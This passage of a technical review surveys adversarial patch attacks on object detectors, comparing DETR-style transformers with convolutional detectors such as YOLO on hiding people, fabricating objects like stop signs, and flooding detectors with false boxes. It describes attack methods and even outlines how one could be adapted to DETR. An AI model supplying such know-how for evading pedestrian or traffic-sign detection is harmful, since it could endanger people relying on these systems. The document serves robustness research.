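The attack combines the encoder and decoder losses with a classification loss, which raises the background score, and a smoothness loss on the patch's pixels. The first three receive weights that change during training. For loss $k$ at step $t$,

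$$w_k=\frac{L_k(t-1)}{L_k(t-2)},\qquad \lambda_k=10\cdot\frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

A loss that has stopped falling has a ratio near 1 and receives more weight than one that is falling quickly. For example, ratios of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 give weights of 4.0, 3.6 and 2.4.

On the INRIA photographs, adaptive weights lowered AP by an average of 57.67 points, compared with 38.41 when each of the three losses had a weight of 1. But the adaptive weights also always add up to 10, while the equal weights add up to 3, and the smoothness loss has a weight of 1 in both cases. Some of the 19-point advantage may therefore come from giving smoothness less relative importance. A fixed weight of 3.3 for each of the three losses would have tested this.

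### Results on five other detectors

The researchers optimised every patch on DETR, using 614 INRIA training images, and measured its transfer to the five other detectors. They tested on 288 INRIA images and on 1,695 COCO images with at least one person. They did not train any patch on COCO images, so the second test also involves a change of dataset. During testing, they placed each patch at the centre of a person.

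The comparison includes five other attacks, all adapted to DETR. AdvPatch, the baseline, only raises background scores. T-SEA varies the training images and randomly disturbs the surrogate network, so that one model behaves somewhat like several. PNA blocks gradients through the attention weights, and GNS rescales unusually mild gradients. The fifth is Patch-Fool. The first column of figures in each table gives clean AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the other columns give the drop in AP points under each attack.

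**INRIA**

| Detector | Clean AP | AdvPatch | T-SEA | Patch-Fool | PNA | GNS | Localized Query Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor DETR | 80.87 | 32.74 | 36.70 | 33.75 | 31.11 | 34.41 | 64.38 |
| DAB-DETR | 79.81 | 26.35 | 34.60 | 33.88 | 29.41 | 37.47 | 60.37 |
| Conditional DETR | 75.04 | 38.29 | 55.52 | 56.30 | 57.38 | 57.26 | 68.53 |
| Deformable DETR | 81.19 | 36.48 | 41.25 | 42.54 | 49.08 | 45.19 | 56.62 |
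| DINO | 84.98 | 16.68 | 18.28 | 12.53 | 23.50 | 22.13 | 38.45 |
| Mean | 80.38 | 30.11 | 37.27 | 35.80 | 38.10 | 39.29 | 57.67 |

**COCO**

| Detector | Clean AP | AdvPatch | T-SEA | Patch-Fool | PNA | GNS | Localized Query Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor DETR | 63.62 | 24.90 | 29.10 | 31.27 | 31.26 | 31.65 | 47.95 |
| DAB-DETR | 64.83 | 25.06 | 29.01 | 28.45 | 27.85 | 30.78 | 43.35 |
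| Conditional DETR | 51.07 | 21.14 | 30.59 | 28.64 | 32.02 | 31.02 | 36.08 |
| Deformable DETR | 65.64 | 25.10 | 26.20 | 26.00 | 29.30 | 28.17 | 37.93 |
| DINO | 64.89 | 21.22 | 18.87 | 20.76 | 22.89 | 22.63 | 30.81 |
| Mean | 62.01 | 23.48 | 26.75 | 27.02 | 28.66 | 28.85 | 39.22 |

The Localized Query Attack did the most damage to every detector on both datasets. On INRIA, its average drop was 27.56 points larger than the baseline's. On COCO, the paper reports an average drop of 33.82 points, 10.34 more than the baseline's, but the five individual results average 39.22, so the correct difference is 15.74 points.

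DINO kept the highest AP in both tests, 46.53 on INRIA and 34.08 on COCO. It was also the only victim model without DETR's standard ResNet-50 backbone, so similar backbone features may explain why AP dropped more on the other four.

The small image size is another limitation. The researchers shrank each image until its longer side was 416 pixels, whereas Carion and colleagues trained DETR on images with shorter sides of 480 to 800 pixels. The shrunken images give DETR at most 169 tokens, compared with 950 for the larger image described earlier. With fewer competing tokens, a patch needs a somewhat smaller lead to capture attention, so the results may not hold at normal resolution.

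The study has no random-content patch as a control for occlusion, although occlusion probably explains little of the damage, since the patch covers only about 4% of a person's box if the box is 0.4 times as wide as it is high. The paper also gives no score for DETR, so it is unknown how much strength the patch loses in transfer. The study included no convolutional detector, so its results cannot show whether object queries make DETR-style detectors easier to fool than YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

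The researchers also displayed the patch on a tablet, filmed the scene with a phone, and tested Anchor DETR and Deformable DETR on the footage with a confidence threshold of 0.7. They show missed detections in frames at 1, 4, 9 and 12 seconds but give no success rate. Lighting, viewing angle and the display medium affected the attack. A bright screen avoids the colour limits of a printer, so the trial provides little evidence about printed patches.

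### How much the decoder loss adds

The researchers tested the two attention losses separately on INRIA, adding each to the baseline. The figures are again drops in AP.

| Attack | Anchor DETR | DAB-DETR | Conditional DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 32.74 | 26.35 | 38.29 | 36.48 | 16.68 | 30.11 |
| With decoder loss | 35.28 | 30.15 | 44.67 | 40.50 | 21.47 | 34.41 |
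| With encoder loss | 56.44 | 61.20 | 55.52 | 49.28 | 33.55 | 51.20 |
| With both losses | 64.38 | 60.37 | 68.53 | 56.62 | 38.45 | 57.67 |

The encoder loss accounts for most of the improvement. It added 21 points to the baseline, while the decoder loss added 4. When the encoder loss was already present, the decoder loss added another 6.5 points on average, but it made the attack slightly weaker on DAB-DETR.

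Even that average is uncertain. The paper gives a mean of 51.98 for the encoder loss, but the five listed results average 51.20. The Conditional DETR entry, 55.52, matches T-SEA's result on that model and may be a copying error. If the published mean is right, the entry should be about 59.4, and the decoder loss adds 5.7 points on average instead of 6.5. The results also have no error bars, so small differences between detectors could come from randomness in patch training.

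The gain is better established than its mechanism. The paper does not report how much the patch changed the residual's share, or whether queries attended more to the patch's tokens than to others. The decoder loss also sends gradients back through the encoder, so it could help by making the encoded features more abnormal in general. Measuring the joint attention matrix with and without the patch would help distinguish these explanations.

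An attack can succeed without a decoder loss. The whole-image attack by Jayasundara and colleagues uses only encoder attention and still reduces DETR's AP to almost zero. It leaves the queries intact, but the encoded image no longer contains information they can use.

### Other attacks on queries

Apart from the Localized Query Attack, most work on queries uses faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to raise the confidence of RT-DETR's 300 queries above a threshold of 0.25. A loss based on the number of detections worked poorly, so they used one that pushes every query towards a confidence of 0.55. A vanishing gradient is again the likely problem with the first loss. It counts detections with a steep sigmoid, which is almost flat at a confidence of 0.05, whereas the replacement pushes equally hard on every query below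 0.55.

A patch may also interfere less with a query that samples less of the image. *Adv3D* (2023) tested adversarial 3D objects on several driving detectors and found that DETR3D, which uses object queries, appeared more resilient than the others. The proposed explanation is that each query samples image features at a single projected point, so fewer samples fall on the adversarial area. The study did not test this by varying the number of points.

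Queries become easier to manipulate when they persist over time. In some video trackers, a query that has found a person carries its state into the next frame, so the image can change the query itself. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks on such trackers. One fills the limited supply of queries with false tracks, and the other shrinks the state vectors of real tracks towards zero and makes them unlike those of the previous frame. The attacks lowered HOTA, a score that combines detection and tracking accuracy, by up to about 30 points and increased identity switches more than tenfold. The researchers used image noise and simulated camera interference rather than static patches, which they considered poorly suited to disrupting many moving objects at once.

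## Where a patch can be placed and still work

Attention-Fool disabled DETR with a patch in the corner of the image. Remote patches can also fool convolutional detectors. Three years earlier, researchers had hidden objects from YOLO with patches that did not touch them. Convolutional features can depend on large areas of the image, although a patch's influence on them tends to fade with distance.

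### Remote patches against YOLO

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter optimised a single patch to maximise YOLOv3's training loss on the correct boxes. During training they pasted it at random positions, rotated it by up to 10 degrees in the image plane and varied its brightness. The patch measured 80 to 120 pixels on a side in 416-by-416-pixel images, or 4% to 8% of the image area.

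At random positions in COCO validation images, the patch lowered mAP (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) from 55.4 to 13.8. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the default for real-time use, mAP fell from 40.9 to 7.2. A printed copy also made objects elsewhere in a webcam's view disappear, but it had less influence on distant objects. At the side of the scene, the patch had to be larger to hide them, and it failed on those that YOLOv3 detected most confidently.

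The COCO figures do not isolate the remote effect, because a patch of this size at a random position often covers part of an object. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They fixed a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the top left corner of 416-pixel images and tested YOLOv2 only on images in which no object of the target class overlapped it. They made a separate patch for each of the 20 Pascal VOC classes, using a loss that lowers the probability of that class, and ignored false boxes on the patch itself.

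These patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24 on images the attacker had not used for training. Optimising a new patch for every image lowered mAP by about the same amount, from 76.04 to 55.42. In the single-image test, plain white and random-noise patches had no effect, as expected for patches that cover no target.

The effect varied widely between classes. AP fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 87.59 to 42.07 for trains, but only from 77.39 to 77.12 for dining tables. YOLOv2 may rely more on the surroundings to recognise some classes, or aeroplanes and trains may extend closer to the corner. On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, a patch in the same corner lowered AP from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people, although both usually appear well below the patch.

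A remote patch can therefore hide some objects from a convolutional detector, even in images the patch was not made for. But these patches covered nearly 6% of the image, about nine times the share that Attention-Fool's largest patch covered, and most of the objects remained detectable.

### False boxes on the patch

A detector can have a low mAP without missing distant objects. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) retested three attacks on YOLOv2, using images in which no target object overlapped the patch. They trained each patch in the top left corner and calculated AP for people both including and excluding the false boxes on the patch. They then moved the patch to the bottom right corner, which required a different set of images.

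| Attack | Top left, all boxes | Top left, without false boxes on the patch | Bottom right, without false boxes on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 76.13 | 76.13 | 80.01 |
| DPatch | 71.42 | 75.01 | 77.87 |
| Lee and Kolter | 10.56 | 74.36 | 78.73 |
| Saha and colleagues | 59.36 | 59.47 | 75.87 |

Nearly all the damage from Lee and Kolter's attack came from false boxes on the patch. Without those boxes, AP fell by less than 2 points. Only the attack by Saha and colleagues had a large effect away from the patch, pushing the probability of a person towards zero in almost a quarter of the image. Even then, the drop in AP shrank from about 17 points with the patch in the corner where it was trained to about 4 in the opposite corner.

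This retest may understate how many people would go undetected in practice. Labarbarie and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.0005, so a person could still count as detected with a score far below any normal threshold. This could help explain why objects disappeared in Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration. Labarbarie and colleagues also trained Lee and Kolter's attack at one fixed position and on an older YOLO, so the retest gives little evidence of how well a patch trained at random positions would work if moved.

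The results also cast doubt on the earlier claim by Liu and colleagues that DPatch's location does not matter. They compared fixed and random positions on Faster R-CNN and explained their finding by the detector's search for proposals all over the image, but a detector that finds the patch anywhere may still find the other objects. Lee and Kolter also note that DPatch never limited its pixels to valid colours. When they added this limit, DPatch left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 39.6 and did only marginally more damage than a random image.

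### How far a convolutional feature can see

The theoretical receptive field sets a hard limit on a patch's reach through convolutions. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how to calculate its width from the layers:

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i<l}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of cells its filter moves at each step. A stride of 2 halves the resolution, so every later filter covers twice as many image pixels. Three layers with filters of width 3 and a stride of 1 give a field 7 pixels wide.

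The software library that accompanies the paper, *receptive field*, lists widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. DETR uses a version of these networks that halves the resolution in a 3 by 3 convolution instead of just before it. This makes the receptive fields 56 pixels narrower. The formula gives the following widths for that version.

| After | Width of a cell | Field in ResNet-50 | Field in ResNet-101 |
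|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution and pooling | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| First group of blocks | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Second group | 8 | 91 | 91 |
| Third group | 16 | 267 | 811 |
| Fourth group | 32 | 427 | 971 |

In an image of 800 by 800 pixels, the receptive field of a cell in ResNet-50's final layer spans just over half the width and covers at most 28% of the area. Attention-Fool's largest patch extended from pixel 48 to pixel 112 horizontally and vertically. Through ResNet-50, it could change the features of cells centred up to about 213 pixels beyond its edge. These cells make up roughly a sixth of the image, and the patch could affect the rest only through the transformer.

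ResNet-101's receptive field is wider than the image, and the same patch could directly affect more than half of the cells. Distance alone therefore doesn't prove that attention spread the patch's effect in that model. Better evidence is that restoring one token recovered most of the lost mAP, even though the patch had altered many others.

Image size also matters. A receptive field of 427 pixels covers a whole 416-pixel image when centred on it, but only part of an 800-pixel one. Saha and colleagues note that the receptive fields of YOLO's final layer span the whole image. Small input images may therefore have helped the remote attacks on YOLO, and the same patches might affect a smaller share of the image in a convolutional detector that processes larger images.

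To test the role of the receptive field, Saha and colleagues replaced the later filters of YOLOv2 with 1 by 1 filters, which do not widen the field, then trained the model and attacked it again. Its mAP was 59.55 without a patch and 59.57 with one. The remote attack no longer worked, but the change had lowered mAP on clean images by 17 points. A less drastic method penalised the detector during training when features outside an object's box influenced its score. This kept clean mAP at 76.09 and reduced the drop caused by the patch from about 21 points to 11.

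### Why influence fades within the receptive field

A feature depends much more on pixels near the centre of its theoretical receptive field than on those near the edge. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. With three filters of width 3, there are 27 routes from the input to one output. Seven start at the central pixel, but only one starts at each end:

$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has seven times as much influence as one at the edge. As layers are added, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve. The width of this curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Fifty such layers have a theoretical field of 101 pixels, but about 95% of the routes through them start in the middle 23 pixels.

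Real networks have learned weights, strides and connections that skip layers, so these proportions do not apply to them directly. But *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found the same general pattern, with a roughly Gaussian effective field that takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) measures this field by adding up, over many images, the gradients of a feature with respect to each pixel.

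The effective field describes the influence of pixels in ordinary images, but an attacker can choose extreme colours and patterns that exploit even weak connections. A remote attack on YOLO is therefore possible even from outside the effective field, though it should get harder with distance.

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured this decline on YOLOv3. They made a patch by Lee and Kolter's method, digitally inserted it at many positions in a photograph of an indoor scene, and recorded YOLOv3's confidence score for a tennis racket. The patch lost its effect when its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's box. Their main camera recorded images 1,280 pixels wide, so if they used it for this test, the limit was just under a third of the image's width.

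That limit applies to one object in one scene. The racket often needed larger or closer patches than other objects, so the same patch might hide a cup from farther away. Schack and colleagues note that the working distance also depends on the size of the patch and the resolution of the scene.

Orientation also limits placement. The patch still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but not when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane. Lee and Kolter's training method rotates the patch by at most 10 degrees, which may explain the limit on rotation.

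Schack and colleagues also tested a patch placed on the object, but against YOLOv5. It lowered the detector's average confidence from 0.67 to 0 for a bottle and from 0.92 to 0.13 for the racket, but a potted plant kept a confidence of 0.51. A patch on an object therefore does not always hide it. The on-object and remote patches attacked different detectors, so these results cannot be used to measure how much better an on-object patch works.

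### Moving a patch from the corner to the centre

The most direct comparison of patch positions across the two architectures uses image classifiers, not detectors. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with 16 by 16 pixel patches, first in the top left corner and then in the centre, optimising a new patch for each image and position. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly. The last two columns show results for attacks with an added loss that draws the classification token's attention to the patch. "384" marks models that take images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of 224 by 224.

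| Model | Ordinary loss, corner | Ordinary loss, centre | Attention loss added, corner | Attention loss added, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 31.1 | – | – |
| ViT-T | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B-384 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| DeiT-T | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B | 16.8 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 40.6 | 45.9 |

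ResNet-50's accuracy fell another 18 points when the patch moved from the corner to the centre, while most of the transformers barely changed. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that transformers are less sensitive to the patch's location. Some of this stability is uninformative, because a model whose accuracy is already close to zero with the patch in the corner cannot drop much further.

Without momentum, the attack is weaker, which leaves more room for accuracy to vary with the patch's position. Moving the patch to the centre in this setting lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 55.1% to 41.5%, but raised DeiT-B's from 36.0% to 44.2% and DeiT-B-384's from 58.8% to 66.5%. The central position therefore gave the attacker no advantage on these transformers.

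In a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50's final theoretical receptive field is wide enough to include the corner patch for practically every cell, so its size can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that the central patch strongly influences more cells. Objects in ImageNet photographs also tend to be near the centre, so the central patch is more likely to cover them.

Testing with the patch only in the corner can exaggerate how much more vulnerable transformers are than convolutional classifiers. Under the ordinary loss, ResNet-50 was 32 points more accurate than DeiT-B with the patch in the corner, but only 10 points more accurate with it in the centre. Fu and colleagues chose a better position for the patch on convolutional classifiers by using a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the output. With one patch, DeiT-S was still about 16 points less accurate than ResNet-50,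 so poor patch placement on ResNet-50 does not seem to explain the whole gap.

Lovisotto and colleagues designed the attack for patches that line up with the transformer's grid of tokens, and both the corner and the central patch did. In DETR, they centred the patch on the receptive field of the token they targeted. A patch on a wall would rarely line up this precisely, and a moving camera would shift it across the grid. The researchers did not test how much of the effect remains when the patch is shifted by half a token.

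### Distance in DETR-style detectors

Patch position matters in Deformable DETR. Alam and colleagues placed several patches in each image and found that an even arrangement did more damage than a random one. They explain that evenly spaced patches are equally accessible from all parts of the image. The result suggests that one patch cannot redirect every token equally well from anywhere. Random placement can leave large areas without a nearby patch, and deformable attention reads only a few points per token.

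The original DETR should be less sensitive to distance because dense attention connects every pair of tokens directly, though a direct connection can still be weak. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* shows an attention map in which scores fall with distance even without a patch, and a patch changes the scores most nearby. These results come from single examples, not averages over a dataset, but they seem to conflict with Attention-Fool's success with a patch in the corner.

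The two findings are compatible because the softmax can hide or exaggerate a decline in the underlying logits. Suppose the patch's logit leads the others by 10 for nearby tokens and by 7 for distant ones. With 625 tokens, the patch gets 97% of the attention from nearby tokens and 64% from distant ones. A weaker patch with leads of 5 and 2 gets 19% and 1%. The lead falls by 3 in both cases, but only the stronger patch gets most of the attention across the whole image.

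Attention-Fool could achieve such a lead because it tailors each patch to one image and a known position, while the patches in the Localized Query Attack study have to work on many photographs. The loss may matter too. Attention-Fool's loss rewards higher logits equally for distant and nearby tokens. A loss applied after the softmax, such as Patch-Fool's, could strengthen the patch's influence mainly where it is already noticeable, often nearby. The Localized Query Attack study does not specify which loss produced the patch in its attention map, so this second explanation is a guess.

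White-box access is a less likely explanation for the fading, since both studies optimised their patches on DETR with full access. It matters more for the success rates, because only Lovisotto and colleagues reported results for the model they used to make the patch.

Each object query tends to detect objects in one region, but this does not necessarily protect objects far from the patch. If the encoder has spread the patch's effect to those objects' tokens, a query will receive damaged features even when the region it usually covers is on the other side of the image from the patch.

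Universality is the least tested of these factors. Saha and colleagues made remote patches for YOLOv2 that worked on new images, but no published study seems to have done the same for the original DETR. Training a patch on many images with Attention-Fool's loss and testing it in the corner of new ones would show whether the remote attack depends on tailoring the patch to each scene.

### Searching for the best position

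An attacker can also use the detector's responses to choose where to place the patch. MohajerAnsari and colleagues divided each image into a grid of possible positions and searched them while optimising the patch's pixels. Their method predicts how promising a position is from how close it is to an object or whether it overlaps one, its texture, and whether it touches the border. The method enlarges the patch if progress stalls.

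An attack counted as successful if it lowered the confidence of the image's top class by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The success rate was 77.5% on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on the transformer YOLOS. A variant that searched without information about the surroundings had rates of 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3%, so knowing where the objects were did not noticeably raise the success rate on any of the three. On Faster R-CNN, however, the variant needed about twice as many queries to the detector (353 instead of 177).

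The paper lists a typical confidence drop of only 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% success rate under this definition, so the results for that detector need caution. The search could place patches on objects, beside them or far away, but the paper doesn't report success by position. The overall rates therefore don't show whether distant patches worked better against YOLOS than against the convolutional detectors.

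No study seems to have moved a patch across a grid of positions on both a convolutional and a DETR-style detector. The closest test, by Schack and colleagues, covers one object and one detector, YOLOv3. A fair comparison would use the same images, input resolution and patch size for both detectors, and optimise a separate patch for each detector at every position. It would also exclude false boxes on the patch, and would record which objects disappear at a normal confidence threshold and how far they are from the patch.

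## Whether a patch can make a detector report objects that are not there

To hide an object, a patch has to push every prediction that could detect it below the confidence threshold $\tau$. A fabrication attack needs only one false prediction to reach it:

$$\max_k s_k\ge\tau$$

This should make fabrication the easier aim, but several different results can count as success. The detector may report the patch itself as an object, such as a stop sign. It may report an object in an empty part of the scene away from the patch. Or it may produce so many false boxes that they slow the system down or crowd out real detections.

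### A patch that passes for an object

DPatch has a targeted mode as well as the untargeted one that disabled Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues replace all of an image's labels with a single one, which has a chosen class $y_t$ and a box $B_t$ around the patch. They then minimise the detector's training loss instead of maximising it:

$$\hat P_t=\arg\min_P\;\mathbb E_{x,s}\left(L(A(x,s,P);y_t,B_t)\right)$$

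Because the labels list no other objects, the loss falls both when the detector reports the patch and when it ignores everything else. A 20-by-20-pixel patch with the target class "tv" lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. In four example images, the detector reported a television at the patch with a probability of at least 0.997.

The mAP figure mostly measures how well the patch hides real objects. A false television lowers AP only for the television class, so the other 19 classes must have lost AP because Faster R-CNN missed, mislabelled or misplaced real objects. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the detector found the false object. They show that the choice of class matters. After the same amount of training, a "cow" patch left an mAP of 0.38 and a "boat" patch left 33.50. With a "bike" patch, the class loss fell almost to zero while the box loss stayed high, so the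 detector gave the patch the intended label but did not locate it accurately.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used printed stickers to try to make a detector report objects that were not there. They describe a loss for YOLOv2 that first raises a box's objectness to 0.2, then raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Once this probability passes 0.5, the product of the two exceeds their detection threshold of 0.1. The formula in the paper does not match this description, because it rewards the class probability only while objectness is *below* 0.2.

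Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of an adversarial sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the success rate varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. The confidence threshold was also below 0.25, a common setting for YOLO. Some of the false signs would probably have disappeared at 0.25.

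In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe attacks in which recognition models mistake inconspicuous patterns for legitimate signs.

### Printed patches in ordinary places

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is the largest test of printed fabrication patches. The researchers made 60 patches, one circular and one square for each combination of ten COCO classes and three convolutional detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places, from various distances and angles. The resulting dataset has 1,011 photographs, each showing one patch that usually covers about 2% of the image.

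Braunegg and colleagues count a "fooling event" when a detector reports a box with a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. They discard boxes more than twice the size of the patch because these might belong to a real object behind it, such as a bench. An event is targeted if the detector also assigns the class the patch was meant to imitate. The table gives the share of patches that caused at least one event in the detector they were made for.

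| Detector | Targeted, digital (%) | Targeted, photographed (%) | Any class, digital (%) | Any class, photographed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Patch size explains part of the drop from digital to photographed patches, because the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image. SSD reported the intended class for only 1% of its own patches that covered less than a tenth of the photograph, but for 41% of those that covered between a tenth and a fifth. Only 22 photographs had patches in the larger size range.

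The figures that count false detections of any class probably overstate the effect of the optimised pattern. Detectors often labelled the square patches as televisions, books or kites, and the round ones as frisbees or doughnuts. A detector may label a brightly coloured disc as a frisbee whatever its pattern, and the dataset includes no harmless printed discs or squares as a control. The targeted rates are better evidence of whether the pattern itself makes detectors report absent objects, and they are low.

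### False boxes away from the patch

APRICOT counts a box only if it overlaps the patch, so it cannot show whether a patch creates objects elsewhere. When Labarbarie and colleagues retested the best-known remote attack on YOLO, most of the damage came from false boxes on the patch, so that attack also offers little evidence of objects created elsewhere. The attack on MVDeTr did cause false detections, but its overall score does not show where they were.

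Convolutional detectors and DETR should differ in where a patch can create false boxes. In a convolutional detector, each candidate box belongs to a cell or an anchor, so a patch can create a box only where it influences the features strongly enough. DETR computes a box from a query's whole vector, without tying it to a cell, so a query that has attended to the patch could in principle output a box anywhere in the image. Attention-Fool shows that one patch can alter the features of distant tokens, but its loss pushes predictions towards the no-object class. Making those tokens resemble a particular object at a particular place is harder, and the paper does not attempt it.

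### Thousands of phantom boxes

Flooding can harm a detector even if nobody acts on the false boxes. NMS has to compare candidates with one another, so more candidates mean more work. Suppose $n$ candidates reach it and none overlap enough for NMS to delete any. It compares the best box with $n-1$ others, the next with $n-2$, and so on:

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Comparing every pair of candidates takes 3,160 comparisons for 80 candidates and about 40 million for 9,000. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) exploited this growth in *Phantom Sponges*, although they describe the worst case as factorial when it is quadratic. Their attack on YOLO adds one fixed pattern of limited strength to the whole of every image, rather than using a patch.

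The main part of their loss raises every candidate that is still below the confidence threshold $T$, which was 0.25:

$$\ell=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C,\;s_c<T}(T-s_c)$$

One term in the attack's loss is zero for candidates already above the confidence threshold, so optimizing it does not push their confidence higher. Another term shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and survive non-maximum suppression (NMS), and a third preserves the detections of real objects. The resulting pattern looks like thousands of tiny cars.

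On driving photographs, a moderate version raised the number of candidates that reached NMS in YOLOv5 from about 80 to 9,000, and the NMS time from 2.2 to 13 milliseconds. The detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. A stronger version produced 19,200 candidates and raised the NMS time to 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. Shapira and colleagues used the stronger version in their video test, where the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second.

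The practical threat seems smaller than one would expect from these figures. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe a later study that retested four attacks of this kind on 15 YOLO models and found that they did not transfer between YOLO versions or sizes. The study also concluded that when NMS runs on a graphics processor, an attacker cannot produce enough candidates to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5, which passes up to 25,000 candidates to NMS, but stayed under 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8, which passes at most 8,000.

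Projected light can flood a detector with false objects in the physical world. The same survey cites DetStorm, a projector attack that increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. A projector can cover much more of a scene than a small printed patch, so this result is weak evidence that a patch could do the same.

### What a fixed set of queries changes

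If a DETR-style detector with $N$ queries reports $R$ real objects and $F$ false ones, then

$$R+F\le N$$

The original DETR has 100 queries, so in a typical COCO image with seven objects, a patch could add up to 93 false boxes before displacing a real one. The query limit is less of an advantage over YOLO than it may seem, because YOLO's standard software also returns at most 300 boxes by default, which matches RT-DETR's 300 queries. However, YOLO applies its limit after NMS has processed all the candidates, whereas RT-DETR never creates more than 300 predictions.

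An attacker can't exploit NMS delay in a detector that doesn't use NMS, or slow down DETR's Hungarian matching, which the survey points out is used only in training. Tests in *TrackFlood* support this part of the argument. Gu and colleagues added a faint fixed pattern to whole driving images, and the running time of all three detectors they tested stayed within 1% of normal. Two of the three, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, are convolutional, so this protection comes from removing NMS and not from using a transformer.

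The tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, still had to process the false boxes. The table gives the average number of boxes and the median time over 593 frames that were not used to train the attack.

| Detector | Boxes per frame, clean → attacked | Tracker time in ms, clean → attacked | Total time compared with clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26, nano | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.35 → 2.93 | 1.11× |
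| YOLOv10, nano | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.26 → 3.60 | 1.24× |
| RT-DETR, large | 22.8 → 65.4 | 3.06 → 6.80 | 1.22× |

RT-DETR gained the most false boxes here but stayed far below its limit of 300, so the query cap did not constrain the attack. The comparison does not show that transformers are more vulnerable to false boxes, because it sets a large RT-DETR against the smallest YOLO models, and RT-DETR already reported almost four times as many boxes on clean frames. The result also varied between attempts, and another pattern of the same strength raised RT-DETR's count only to 36.8. On four full sequences, which were less crowded on average, the tracker slowed by a factor of 1.57 when it used RT-DETR's detections and 2.50 when it used YOLOv10's.

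Self-attention among the queries may also make floods harder to cause. It discourages duplicates, so several queries that respond to the same patch should normally produce only one box. To create many false boxes, an attacker would have to make them look like separate objects or disrupt the exchange between queries. RT-DETR's resistance to the count-based loss in *TrackFlood* fits this idea, but weak gradients could explain it just as well. Self-attention should make little difference when the attacker wants a single false object, since NMS would also reduce overlapping boxes on a patch to one.

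A patch that creates a false object might also make the detector miss a real one. Each query tends to cover one region, so a patch beside a pedestrian could occupy the query that would otherwise have detected that person, even though the detector usually has plenty of spare queries. Another query might then detect the person instead, as might happen after a hiding attack. This is a deduction from the architecture, and none of these experiments tests it.

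An attacker could adapt DPatch's targeted mode to DETR without much difficulty. The attacker would label the patch as the only object, let DETR's matching step assign that label to the most suitable query, and adjust the patch to minimise the usual training loss. Keeping the labels of the real objects as well would train the patch to create a false detection without also training it to hide those objects.

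### YOLO11 and RT-DETR on APRICOT

One study has compared the two kinds of detector on patches designed to make a detector report objects that are not there. In *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) ran the convolutional YOLO11m and the transformer-based RT-DETR-50 on the APRICOT photographs.

| Measure | YOLO11m | RT-DETR-50 |
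|---|---|---|
| Two accuracy scores, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 and 0.12 | 0.17 and 0.13 |
| Misclassifications | 123 | 406 |
| "Robust detections" | 1,052 | 1,417 |

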